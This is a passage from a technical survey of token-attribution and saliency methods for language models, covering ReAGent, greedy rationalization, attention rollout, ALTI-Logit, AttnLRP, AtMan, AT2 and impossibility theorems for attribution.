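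Language models trained only on complete text can handle text with gaps badly. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-2 a single visible token, "the", placed somewhere other than the first position, and its top prediction for the next word was "the" again. They also built an artificial language in which each text has 17 random binary digits, an equals sign and then whichever digit was in the majority. They trained one model on complete texts in this language and another on texts with random tokens missing. The two models did equally well when they could see the full text. When only a few digits were visible, a model should have been unsure of the majority, but only the one trained on incomplete texts was.

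Two models can behave identically on every complete text and still give different removal scores, because ordinary training doesn't determine how they respond to incomplete text. The scores therefore partly measure behavior that never affects the model's normal use.

A recent proposal avoids choosing a substitute by using all of them. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, put every token in the vocabulary into the gap in turn and take a weighted average:

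score of token i = log [ p(answer | prompt) / Σ_v p(v | rest of the prompt) × p(answer | prompt with v in place i) ]

The weight p(v | rest of the prompt) is the model's probability for token v in that place, computed from its next-token probabilities with Bayes' rule. The denominator is then the answer's probability averaged over the possible tokens in that place, using these weights. This method doesn't require choosing a baseline, and unlikely substitutes have little effect on the result.

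Even substitutes that the model rates as likely may not make sense to a reader. In one case, a small Llama model gave a muddled reply to a prompt that began with the label "Passage", which the model reads as two tokens. The second, "age", got a negative score, and the substitute "entence" had more support. Changing the label to "Sentence" produced a coherent reply, and so did the non-word "Passentence".

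Averaging over every possible substitute takes a lot of computation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 30-token prompt requires 1.5 million altered prompts. Shilpika and colleagues tested seven prompts on models with under two billion parameters, and suggest averaging over only the most likely substitutes. Redundancy also remains a problem. If the rest of the prompt makes a token easy to guess, the average is close to the original probability, so the token scores about 0.

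### ReAGent

Zhao and Shan designed ReAGent (short for Recursive Attribution Generator) for text generation, and it tries to handle both problems. It replaces many tokens at once, which helps with redundancy, and it takes the substitutes from RoBERTa, a model that learned to fill in blanks in text. It works like this:

1. Give every earlier token a random score.
2. Pick 30% of those tokens at random and replace them with RoBERTa's predictions.
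3. Run the model on the altered text and record Δp, the target's original probability minus its new one.
4. Raise the scores of the replaced tokens and lower the scores of the rest, by an amount that grows with Δp. If the probability went up instead of down, do the opposite.
5. Stop if the top-scoring tokens are enough to support the prediction. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The amount in step 4 is

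log[(1 + Δp) / (1 − Δp)]

and a softmax turns the running totals into scores that add up to 1. Suppose the replacements lower the probability of "noir" from 0.84 to 0.24. Then Δp is 0.6 and the amount is log(1.6/0.4), or about 1.39. Each replaced token gains 1.39 and each kept token loses 1.39, so after the softmax the score of a replaced token has grown 16-fold relative to a kept one. A single round can't show which of the replaced tokens was responsible. Over many rounds, tokens that don't matter are sometimes on the winning side and sometimes on the losing side, while a token that matters keeps gaining.

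In the Tokyo example, both clues fall into the same random 30% in roughly 9% of rounds. In those rounds Δp is 0.8 and both clues gain importance, whereas leave-one-out never removes them together. Three equivalent clues fall into the same 30% in only about 3% of rounds, so ReAGent needs more rounds as redundancy grows.

The stopping rule works against this. ReAGent replaces the lowest-scoring 70% of tokens and stops if the target is still among the model's top three predictions. As published, the algorithm checks this rule before its first update. In the Tokyo example, a random ranking puts at least one clue in the top 30% about half the time, and the run could then end at once with random scores. Zhao and Shan average three runs with different random starts, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. (The settings are also hard to pin down. The paper gives the maximum number of rounds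 as 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 in different places, and one passage has the stopping rule replace five tokens instead of 70%.)

The six GPT and OPT models in the tests have 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters and date from 2022 or earlier, so the results are now historical. The tests compared the method with seven others and a random map on three sets of prompts: word pairs with a distraction between them, short stories followed by a "why" question, and the openings of Wikipedia biographies. They used two scores. Soft-NC is high if blurring the top-scoring tokens changes the prediction, and Soft-NS is high if keeping those tokens preserves it. Both are reported as the logarithm of the ratio to a random map's score, so 0 means no better than chance.

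ReAGent had the best average in 17 of 18 comparisons. Its lead was widest on the word pairs, where its Soft-NC averaged 5.40, compared with 1.87 for second-placed Integrated Gradients. On the biographies it only just beat LIME on average, 1.98 to 1.91, and it clearly lost in some individual cases. With the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, for example, LIME scored 5.79 and ReAGent 2.93. A plausible reason for the weaker results on biographies is that a biography can continue in many ways, so no small set of tokens determines the next one.

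In the appendix, Zhao and Shan also report running ReAGent with random tokens from the vocabulary in place of RoBERTa's predictions. Random tokens gave a higher Soft-NC on all six models, for example 6.91 against 2.74 on GPT-J, and a higher Soft-NS on four of them. This is surprising if fluent substitutes make a map faithful. But the random version also ran for an average of 3,100 to 4,900 rounds, depending on the model, against 108 to 364 with RoBERTa. The extra rounds may explain the better scores, and nobody ran the RoBERTa version for as many. Soft-NC also damages the text in an unnatural way when it tests a map, which could favour maps made from unnatural text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* says that RoBERTa improves the altered texts but requires more computation, yet in this experiment its main benefit was that the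 procedure finished sooner.

Comparisons from 2026 use ReAGent as a baseline for newer methods. It comes second to HETA on the story-and-science test by Pramanik and colleagues, whose scale is impossible. Shilpika and colleagues report that their own method beats or comes close to its rivals, including ReAGent, in most cases.

### The smallest set of tokens that suffices

All the methods so far score every token. Vafa and colleagues instead look for a rationale, the smallest set of earlier tokens from which the model would still pick the same next token. In one example, a news sentence reports that the Supreme Court turned down a challenge to the constitutionality of the death penalty. To predict "constitutionality", GPT-2 needs only "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the".

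Finding the smallest set exactly is infeasible for long texts, since the number of possible sets doubles with each extra token. Greedy rationalization instead builds the set one token at a time. Suppose the target is "bark" and the set so far contains only "dogs". Adding "loud" gives "bark" a probability of 0.41, adding "hungry" gives 0.13, and adding "The" or "and" gives 0.04 or less. The method adds "loud" and keeps adding tokens until "bark" is the most likely next word. Most of these runs are on very short texts, which limits the computation needed.

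When two clues are redundant, the method includes one and leaves out the other. In the Tokyo example, the rationale might contain "Japan" but not "yen", or the reverse, and a reader could easily think the missing word is irrelevant. The method also doesn't show degrees of importance, since each token is either in the rationale or not.

A method that starts from an almost empty text depends on how the model handles missing words. Vafa and colleagues therefore first fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on texts with random words missing, which stops GPT-2 from following "the" with "the". Zhao and Shan object that the rationales then explain the fine-tuned model instead of the original. The objection seems right. Vafa and colleagues found that fine-tuning did no harm to predictions on complete texts, but their experiment with binary digits shows that two models can be equally accurate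 on complete texts and still differ in other respects.

To test the method, they built the Long-Range Agreement data, which Zhao and Shan and several later papers reuse. Each prompt contains one word of a related pair and leads up to the other. One prompt mentions a flight landing in Japan, digresses about a dream, and ends with "I was staying in the capital,". The pairs come from 15 categories, and the test uses only prompts where the model makes the same prediction with and without the digression. A good rationale should therefore include "Japan" and nothing from the dream.

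Greedy rationales averaged 7.1 tokens, about 1.2 times the true minimum on the 40 prompts where an exhaustive search was feasible. All of them included the key word, and 43% avoided the digression completely. For the other methods, Vafa and colleagues added tokens from the highest score down until the model made its original prediction again. Each of these methods needed at least 14.5 tokens on average, and at most 13% of its sets avoided the digression.

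Longer sets have more chances to include a stray word, so the comparison favours the greedy method. Zhao and Shan repeated the comparison on a smaller GPT-2, with every method's sets cut to the length of the greedy ones. Greedy sets then avoided the digression 67% of the time and ReAGent's sets 71%, but the greedy method found the key word in all cases and ReAGent in 93%. Much of the original gap was probably due to length.

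### Shortening the text from the left

Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, avoid gaps in the text by giving the model only the last token before the target, then the last two, the last three and so on. Developers commonly cut training text into chunks that start at arbitrary points, so models trained this way have already processed texts with missing beginnings.

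For each length c, they measure how far the model's prediction is from the one it makes with the longest context. The measure, D(c), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. A token's score is the drop in D when the context grows just enough to include it:

score = D(context without the token) − D(context with the token)

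In a passage from a Harry Potter novel that ends "mortally afraid of birds", some of the largest drops come when the context is extended to include "owl" and "swooped", which appear two sentences earlier.

Like Shapley values, these scores measure what each token adds when it joins the context, but they use a single order, with the nearest token first. In the Tokyo example, "yen" is nearer to the target, so it gets all the credit and "Japan" gets none. A high score shows that the token added information that the text between it and the target didn't already contain. Cífka and Liutkus warn against reading it as the token's importance in isolation.

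Across eight English documents and three models, scores fell steadily with distance from the target. These findings don't establish whether distant words matter little or nearer words usually repeat what the distant ones contribute. The method takes little compute, since about one run per token of a document yields the scores for every target in it.

### Noise in place of removal

Noiser, a method by Ghasemi Madani and colleagues, adds random noise to a token's embedding instead of removing the token. For each token, it searches for the largest amount of noise that leaves the model's top prediction unchanged, then takes the smallest of these amounts. It adds that amount to each token in turn and scores the token by how much the target's probability falls. Limiting the noise this way is meant to keep the altered text within the range where the model works normally.

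Adding noise reduces the replacement problem but doesn't solve it, because a noisy embedding still isn't the embedding of any word. Because the noise is limited, Noiser is closer to a test of sensitivity than to a test of removal. It also alters one token at a time, so both clues in the Tokyo example would again score 0. The search takes ten steps per token, or 10,000 runs for a prompt of 1,000 tokens.

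On six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, Noiser had the highest combined Soft-NC and Soft-NS on all three sets of prompts. On simple factual prompts it averaged 1.81, while the best of the nine other methods scored 0.59. On biographies it averaged 5.58, and plain occlusion came second with 3.67. On Long-Range Agreement it averaged 5.07 and occlusion 3.01, but most of the other methods' scores on that set are identical to four decimal places for two Gemma models, which suggests a copying error.

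Searching for the exact noise limit for each prompt may add little. Noise scaled only to the size of the embedding averaged 1.72 on the factual prompts, close to Noiser's 1.81, and did better than Noiser on both Gemma models. Keeping the noise small clearly helps, since noise with no scaling averaged 1.09.

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues also gave the top-scoring half of each prompt's words to a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and asked it to guess the missing word. It guessed correctly from 51% of the sets chosen by plain occlusion and 45% of those chosen by Noiser. It also needed the fewest words to guess correctly when occlusion chose them. This is evidence that occlusion picks informative words, but weaker evidence that the smaller model used them, because the larger model may rely on different words.

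## Importance as information flow inside the network

Deleting "black" and measuring how far the probability of "noir" falls shows that the prediction depends on "black", but not how information from "black" reached the prediction. Flow methods trace that information through the network in the single run that produced the prediction, which is possible because a transformer works largely by addition. Each position in the text has a vector that starts as the embedding of its token. Every layer adds more vectors to it, some of which carry information from earlier positions. The model computes the logits for the next token from the final vector at the last position.

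A token's logit is the product of that final vector with a fixed vector u for the token. As Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, set out, the logit therefore splits into one part for each vector added along the way:

logit = x · u + sum over layers of (a_l · u) + sum over layers of (m_l · u)

Here x is the embedding at the last position, a_l is the vector that layer l's attention block adds there, and m_l is the vector that its feed-forward block adds. In the French example, the logit of 6 for "noir" might consist of 0.3 from the embedding of "est", 3.5 from the attention blocks and 2.2 from the feed-forward blocks. The attention part splits further by the position each piece came from.

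These contributions are a strong foundation for a saliency map because they describe the computation the model performed on the unaltered text. A gradient instead predicts the effect of a tiny change, and a removal test has to put something in place of the removed text. One run also yields the contributions of every layer and position.

### How attention works

An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query vector from that position's vector, and a key vector for the same position and every earlier one. The dot product of the query and a key gives a raw attention score, and a softmax turns these scores into attention weights that add up to 1. At "est", for example, a head might give "black" a weight of 0.6 and divide the other 0.4 among the remaining tokens.

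The head also computes a value vector for each position, multiplies it by that position's attention weight and adds up the results. The queries and keys thus determine how much of each value vector goes into the sum. The block then adds the outputs of all its heads to the vector at the current position. Feed-forward blocks transform each position's vector separately, so content moves between positions only through attention.

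### Raw attention and rollout

The map that requires the least extra computation displays the attention weights, which the model already computes. One version averages the weights over all heads and layers. Another, last-layer attention, uses only the weights of the final layer. In both, the map for a generated token comes from the weights at the position just before it, where the model predicts that token.

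By the upper layers, however, the vector at a position no longer represents only its own token. If "chien" takes in content from "black" in layer 1, then a head that gives weight to "chien" in layer 2 also picks up some of "black". Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tracks this mixing. It averages the heads of each layer into a table W, in which each row lists one position's weights on all the others. It then assumes that half of each new vector comes from attention and half from the old vector at the same position:

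A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

where I is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. For a network with L layers, the rollout is the matrix product

R = A_L × … × A_2 × A_1

and the last row of R is the map. Here is an invented example with three tokens and two layers:

| | black | chien | est |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 weights at "chien" | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Layer 1 weights at "est" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
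| Layer 2 weights at "est" | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Rollout at "est" | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.48 |

Averaging with the identity turns the first three rows into (0.3, 0.7, 0), (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). The rollout is then 0.4 × (0.3, 0.7, 0) + 0.6 × (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) = (0.18, 0.34, 0.48). Last-layer attention gives "black" a score of zero, but rollout gives it 0.48 because it includes the content that arrived through "chien".

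Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each token with an "unknown" marker and measured the effect on the prediction. In the final layer, the rank correlation with these effects was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment classifier, they compared the scores with gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

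Both of these models could use the whole sentence at every position, whereas a GPT-style model can use only the current and earlier tokens. Abnar and Zuidema warn that this biases rollout towards the start of the text. The bias can be large. Suppose a text has three tokens and every head spreads its weight evenly over the tokens available to it. After two layers, rollout at the third position gives the first token 0.32 and the second 0.24. After 12 layers, the first token has 0.94. Its share grows because the first token can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there.

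*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses words such as "influence" only for what the rollout matrix describes, not for how the network's vectors evolve.

### Why the weights mislead

An attention weight doesn't reflect the length of the value vector it multiplies. A token with a weight of 0.7 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.07, while a token with a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 3 adds one of length 0.6. The second token contributes far more, but a map of the weights ranks it lower.

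This matters most for the first token of a text. A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to what the head does. Many language models learn to put the spare weight on the first token, which every later position can use, and to give that token a value vector so small that it adds almost nothing. Such a token is called an attention sink. The first word of a prompt can therefore dominate an attention map without contributing any content. Sinks are learned during training, so their effect adds to the bias in rollout, which appears even when attention is uniform.

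One remedy is to multiply each weight by the length of its value vector. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) lists several methods that do this before combining the layers. Length still isn't enough, because a long vector may point in a direction that doesn't affect the target's logit.

These problems are part of an older dispute over whether attention explains anything. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) summarizes the case against it. Jain and Wallace found that attention weights agree poorly with gradients and can often be changed without changing the output much. Serrano and Smith found that the weights help predict the effect of setting them to zero, but that gradients predict it better. Wiegreffe and Pinter, among others, reply that attention can support meaningful interpretations even if it isn't an explanation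 in itself. Disagreement with gradients is weak evidence against attention, since gradients also have faults. The finding that altered weights can leave the output unchanged is more serious, although the model never computed those altered weights.

Plain attention has done better in recent tests than this history suggests. Jantsch and colleagues compared several methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using factual sentences (Known 1000), questions about a passage (SQuAD) and film reviews (IMDb). They recorded the probability of the correct next token after replacing the highest-scoring tokens with zero vectors, and again after keeping only the highest-scoring tokens. The table shows the second result minus the first, so higher is better.

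| Method | Facts | Passages | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Last-layer attention | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Average attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |

Rollout, the more principled method, did worse than either simple version on all three sets, and worse than random scores on the factual sentences. Its bias towards early tokens is a likely reason. (The paper's own method, which passes the target's vector u backwards through the layers, scored highest on all three.)

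### ALTI-Logit

ALTI-Logit, by Ferrando and colleagues, starts from the sum at the top of this section. For each layer, it computes how much the vector from each earlier position adds to the target's logit. It then uses a mixing table similar to rollout's to work out how much of each vector came from each input token. The table's entries depend on the vectors that the positions contribute, so a sink with a tiny value vector gets little credit.

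In their example, the target is "time", as in "Once upon a time". At one layer, the vector at the second position adds 10 to the target's logit and the vector at the third adds 4. "Upon" makes up half of the vector at the second position and a quarter of the one at the third, so its score at that layer is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. Adding each token's scores from all layers gives the map. A score can also be negative, which means the token counts against the target.

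The quantity conserved is the logit. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025), which compares these methods, expresses this as token scores plus feed-forward contributions adding up to the logit, apart from constant bias terms. The token scores alone don't add up to the logit because ALTI-Logit doesn't trace the feed-forward blocks' outputs back any further, so in the invented example the 2.2 from those blocks would go to no token. This is a large omission if, as several studies suggest, feed-forward blocks store much of a model's factual knowledge, since a prompt word may matter mainly because it triggers a stored fact.

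ALTI-Logit also makes two approximations within the attention blocks. It treats the attention weights as fixed, so it credits the tokens whose content moved but not the tokens that caused the heads to select that content. It treats the normalisation factor, by which each layer rescales its input, as fixed too. The mixing table is a third approximation because it describes each vector as a blend of input tokens, although the feed-forward blocks have transformed the vector in ways that no blend captures.

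Ferrando and colleagues tested the maps on grammatical choices, such as choosing between "has" and "have" after a subject containing the word "report". On models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the maps matched the grammatically decisive word more closely than gradient or removal maps did. A simpler version without the mixing table did about as well overall, but tracing the mixing helped when the decisive word was far from the verb. This tests plausibility, because the researchers decided in advance which word should matter.

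### Information Flow Routes

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) treats the network as a graph. Each node is the vector at one position after one block, and each edge is a vector that flows into a node. The method starts from the final vector at the last position, scores the incoming edges and keeps those whose share is above a threshold. It then moves down to the nodes where those edges began and repeats these steps until it reaches the embeddings.

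An edge z scores highly if it is close to the total y at the node:

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖y − z‖, 0)

The length ‖ ‖ here is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in a vector. Suppose (4, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 0) flow into a node. Their total is (4, 2), which has length 6. The differences between the total and the three vectors have lengths 1, 4 and 7, so the proximities are 5, 2 and 0. Dividing by their sum gives shares of 0.71, 0.29 and 0.

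The method conserves the total share at each node, which is always 1, but not the logit, so a share of 0.29 can't be converted into an amount of logit or probability. Like ALTI-Logit, it holds the attention weights and the rescaling fixed. The third vector in the example shows that an edge pulling against the total gets a score of zero, although removing it would change the result.

The scores are also limited because they describe the final vector as a whole and are calculated without the target's own vector u. The map is therefore the same for "noir" and for a foil such as "brun". Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) build on this method with FlashTrace in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*. They describe proximity as a measure of how much of a token's representation is passed on, rather than of its direct causal effect.

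Ferrando and Voita designed Information Flow Routes mainly to find which attention heads matter. The usual alternative, patching, replaces an internal vector with the one from a contrasting prompt and measures the effect. Each replacement takes a separate run. An automated patching method took 8 minutes, and Information Flow Routes took 5 seconds, on 50 sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to supply the recipient's name. The routes largely consisted of the heads that patching had found, plus some general-purpose ones. *The Same But Different* (2024) applies both methods to multilingual models and also reports that the routes tend to be larger and include more generic components.

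The method did badly at scoring tokens in the comparison by Jantsch and colleagues. It scored −4.27 on the factual sentences and −0.51 on the reviews, both below random scores, and 12.35 on the passages.

### AttnLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, passes the target's logit backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each operation until it reaches the embeddings. Where an operation is a plain sum, each input gets a share proportional to what it added. If two inputs add 6 and 4 to an output of 10, and the output has a relevance of 5, they receive 3 and 2. The relevance in every layer should then add up to the logit. Ding, Liu and colleagues used LRP to make their maps for Chinese–English translation.

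Attention is harder because it multiplies and normalises. Earlier versions of LRP for transformers dealt with this by holding the attention weights fixed, as ALTI-Logit does. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) proposed rules in *AttnLRP* that also pass relevance back through the weights:

1. Where the network multiplies an attention weight by a value, each gets half of the relevance. This matches the Shapley values in the Tokyo example when both clues are needed, since a product is zero if either factor is zero.
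2. At the softmax, the relevance of raw score x_i is x_i × (R_i − w_i × sum of all R_j), where w_i is the attention weight that the score produced and R_i is the relevance of that weight.
3. Where a layer rescales its input, the relevance passes through unchanged.

The second rule breaks exact conservation. If all the raw scores were zero, the softmax would still give each of N tokens a weight of 1/N, so part of its output doesn't come from its inputs. AttnLRP assigns the relevance of that part to a hidden bias and traces it no further. Achtibat and colleagues count this relevance as preserved because the bias accounts for it, but the token scores no longer add up to the logit. The third rule is an approximation that keeps the method usable, since an ordinary linear approximation of the rescaling would assign about 99% of the relevance to the bias.

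Passing relevance through the weights matters when one phrase determines which other phrase the model uses. *DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a related method, gives the example of a passage that names William Shakespeare and the composer William Walton, and a question about "the author of the play". A method that holds the weights fixed can credit "Shakespeare", whose content reaches the answer, but tends to miss "author", which helps the model select Shakespeare.

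Achtibat and colleagues tested their rules by removing tokens from the lowest score up, then from the highest score down, and measuring the gap between the two resulting curves, where a larger gap is better. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia text with LLaMA 2 7B, AttnLRP scored 10.93, LRP with fixed attention weights 7.85, Integrated Gradients 4.05 and plain rollout −3.49. Rollout with gradient-weighted attention scored 9.79, so making the map depend on the target seems to remove most of rollout's weakness.

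In a question-answering test with Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, AttnLRP's top-scoring token was inside the annotated answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% with fixed weights. On Flan-T5-XL, which has no experts, the figures were 94% and 91%. AttnLRP uses a single real run of the model, so the selection of experts can't change partway through as it does along the path of Integrated Gradients.

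AttnLRP is closer to gradient methods than its description suggests. Arras and colleagues show that it can be computed as input times gradient, with some of the derivatives replaced by LRP's rules. AttnLRP needs only about one backward pass, but it doesn't guarantee that two networks with identical outputs get identical maps, as Sundararajan and colleagues wanted.

The rankings in these papers don't carry over from one test to the next. Jantsch and colleagues found Information Flow Routes worse than chance on two of three sets, but Liang and colleagues, using Qwen3-8B, found it better than AttnLRP, ReAGent and simple removal on all 13 of their retrieval and reasoning tasks. Jantsch and colleagues explained a single next token, whereas Liang and colleagues explained a whole response, where a method that ignores the choice of target may lose less. Both groups were also proposing rival methods,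 so neither had a reason to tune Information Flow Routes carefully.

### AtMan

The methods so far observe attention, but one can also change it. AtMan, from Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), measures the effect of suppressing attention to one token at a time. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the full text and record the target's cross-entropy, which is its log-probability with the sign reversed.
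2. Choose a token and multiply every raw attention score for it by 0.1, in all heads and layers, before the softmax.
3. Run the model again. The rise in cross-entropy is the token's score.
4. Repeat for each of the other tokens.

With the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and" and the target "fries", the original cross-entropy is 1.72, and "burgers" gets the highest score, 14.2.

AtMan is a removal method that avoids some of the problems caused by gaps. Every token keeps its position and value vector, so the sentence stays intact. AtMan also needs no backward pass, which Deiseroth and colleagues say takes almost twice as much memory as an ordinary run. Like leave-one-out, it requires one run per token.

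To handle redundant clues, a variant also suppresses tokens whose embeddings are similar to that of the chosen token. This should work well for a name that appears five times, but it may not help with "Japan" and "yen", whose embeddings could be too far apart to count as similar.

Because raw attention scores can be negative, the multiplication can increase a token's weight instead of reducing it. For example, multiplying −5 by 0.1 gives −0.5, a higher score. AtMan can therefore amplify a token in the heads that had given it little weight. This might contribute to its uneven results in the tests by Achtibat and colleagues. Its top-scoring token fell inside the annotated answer 86% of the time on Mixtral, but AtMan scored −0.20 on film reviews, slightly worse than random.

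### AT2

Averaging attention over all heads treats every head as equally informative. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cast doubt on this with an example in which Phi-3.5-mini answers a question about the shortest field goal in a report on an American football match. One head gave high weights to the three distances mentioned in the answer, while two others gave high weights to seemingly unrelated parts of the report. The average over all heads was highest for a seemingly arbitrary token.

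Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient for each head:

score of token i = sum over heads of (coefficient of the head × its attention to token i)

where the attention is the average over the generated tokens in the span to explain. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it needs 1,024 coefficients.

AT2 learns the coefficients by removing tokens and measuring the effect. For each training example, it drops each prompt token with probability one half, by blocking all attention to it, and records the new probability of the model's original answer. It does this 32 times per example, so training on 2,000 examples takes about 64,000 forward passes. It then adjusts the coefficients so that the total score of the remaining tokens correlates as closely as possible with the log-odds of the answer.

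Once AT2 is trained, it produces each map quickly. On Llama-3.1-8B, it took less than half the time of one forward pass and about an eighth of the time of one backward pass, even when it had to recompute the attention weights. An obvious alternative, similar to LIME, is to fit a separate weighted sum to random removals for each new answer, which takes at least 32 forward passes. At that rate, AT2 uses less computation overall, including its training, after about 2,000 answers.

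To measure accuracy, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested how far the answer's log-probability falls without the five highest-scoring parts of the input, and how well the scores rank the effects of random removals. They used 400 examples from each of six datasets. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini generated the answers based on a text, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model generated the answers that follow written reasoning. AT2 consistently beat gradient norms and average attention, and performed about as well as the separate fits with many removals. Average attention was nearly as accurate as AT2 on some models but poor on Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself, so the useful heads seem to be much the same across tasks.

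Cohen-Wang and colleagues use removals to define influence and to train and test AT2. The results therefore show that attention can predict the effects of removal with little compute, but not that AT2 follows content through the network. Its formula includes only direct attention from the generated tokens to the prompt. If information from "black" reaches "est" through "chien", no term represents that route, although training may favour heads whose attention weights happen to rise and fall with it. Like any simple sum, AT2 also can't distinguish two interchangeable clues from two that are both necessary.

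A more practical test used HotpotQA, where each question needs facts from two passages mixed with several irrelevant ones. Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the passages that AT2 scored highest and had the model answer again. The answers improved more than when they chose the passages with average attention or with a separate fit to 32 removals.

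## The view that these maps cannot settle what a model relied on

Some saliency maps clearly do better than others in tests, but a sceptic can still doubt that even the best map shows what a model relied on. Someone who sees "black" shaded for "noir" will probably conclude that the model used "black" and that changing the word would change the output. For one popular group of methods, there is a proof that such conclusions don't follow from the scores.

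### A theorem about complete and linear methods

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that if an attribution method is both complete and linear, someone who has only its scores can't count on doing better than random guessing when predicting how a model's output would respond to a change in one input feature.

When a model's output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are both linear and complete.

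The theorem has two conditions. First, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of changes the person is asking about. Second, for any behaviour near the input, the class of possible models must include models that behave that way there and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition, but linear models don't, and for them the scores do reveal how the output responds.

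Functions of a single variable are enough to show the idea. Take 0 as the baseline and 1 as the input:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 4x up to x = 0.5, and 3 − 2x after that

h(x) = 3x − 1 up to x = 0.5, and x after that

With only one variable, completeness fixes the score, which must equal the whole change in the output.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
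| f | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| g | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| h | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1.1 |

Both f and g get a score of 1, yet raising x slightly from 1 raises f and lowers g. The functions f and h are identical near 1, but their scores differ because they start from different values.

The general proof works the same way. Choose any behaviour near the input and any score, and you can build a model that has both by adjusting what the function does on the way to the baseline. A rule for reading the scores must therefore give the same verdict on a rising model and a falling one. Bilodeau and colleagues express this as

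specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here specificity is the rule's lowest chance of a correct verdict when the model behaves one way, and sensitivity is its lowest chance when the model behaves the other way. A coin flip achieves 0.5 on both, which already reaches the limit.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, which might be less prone to this problem than a contrived function like g. They used five datasets of tabular data and three of images, and trained ten networks on each. They measured how well each method's scores predicted whether the output would be higher on average if a feature rose or if it fell, within 10% of its range, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a common implementation of Shapley values, were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular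 data, but no method did much better than chance on individual pixels. The experiments included no language models, so it is unclear how far the results carry over to text.

### What the theorem leaves open

Gradient norms, leave-one-out scores and attention weights aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient correctly indicates sensitivity to a small enough change. In the example, the slope at 1 is 1 for f and −2 for g, so the gradient distinguishes them. Nguyen adds that Integrated Gradients also falls outside the theorem on a mixture-of-experts model, where its scores don't add up. That is correct, but falling outside the theorem doesn't make a method reliable.

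A more useful reply is that people usually ask what would happen if a word were removed, rather than how a model would respond to a slightly different embedding. If removing the word means replacing it with the baseline, the theorem no longer applies, because the change reaches the baseline.

Integrated Gradients doesn't reliably answer that question either. In the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂), it gives x₂ a score of 0, yet returning x₂ alone to its baseline would lower the output from 1 to 0. It would be a mistake to read that score as meaning that x₂ made no difference. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a similar reading in an analysis of clinical trials, which took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's outcome.

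They advise stating the question exactly and then running the model to answer it, which can take a lot of computation. They estimate that testing whether an image model responds to a watermark covering ten pixels takes roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Questions about text are often much narrower. Testing whether a particular sentence in a prompt made an answer more likely takes two runs, one with the sentence and one without. Redundant clues and the choice of what to put in place of the removed sentence still complicate the result, but the comparison directly addresses the question asked.

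### Two methods, one prediction

If maps revealed what a model relied on, different methods should roughly agree about the same prediction. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) measured this agreement indirectly in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*. They gave two small Llama language models multiple-choice questions and had each model write five explanations of its own answer. They then scored the words of the question for their importance to the answer and, separately, to the explanation. A high rank correlation between the two sets of scores means the explanation drew on the same words as the answer.

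On a set of common-sense questions, the average correlation for the 8-billion-parameter model was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with Integrated Gradients. So how closely this model's explanations match its answers depends heavily on the scoring method.

The two methods also ranked the five explanations of each answer from best match to worst. Over 10,880 questions, they ranked the same explanation first about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five items would on average agree just as much, although Admoni and colleagues call this agreement moderate.

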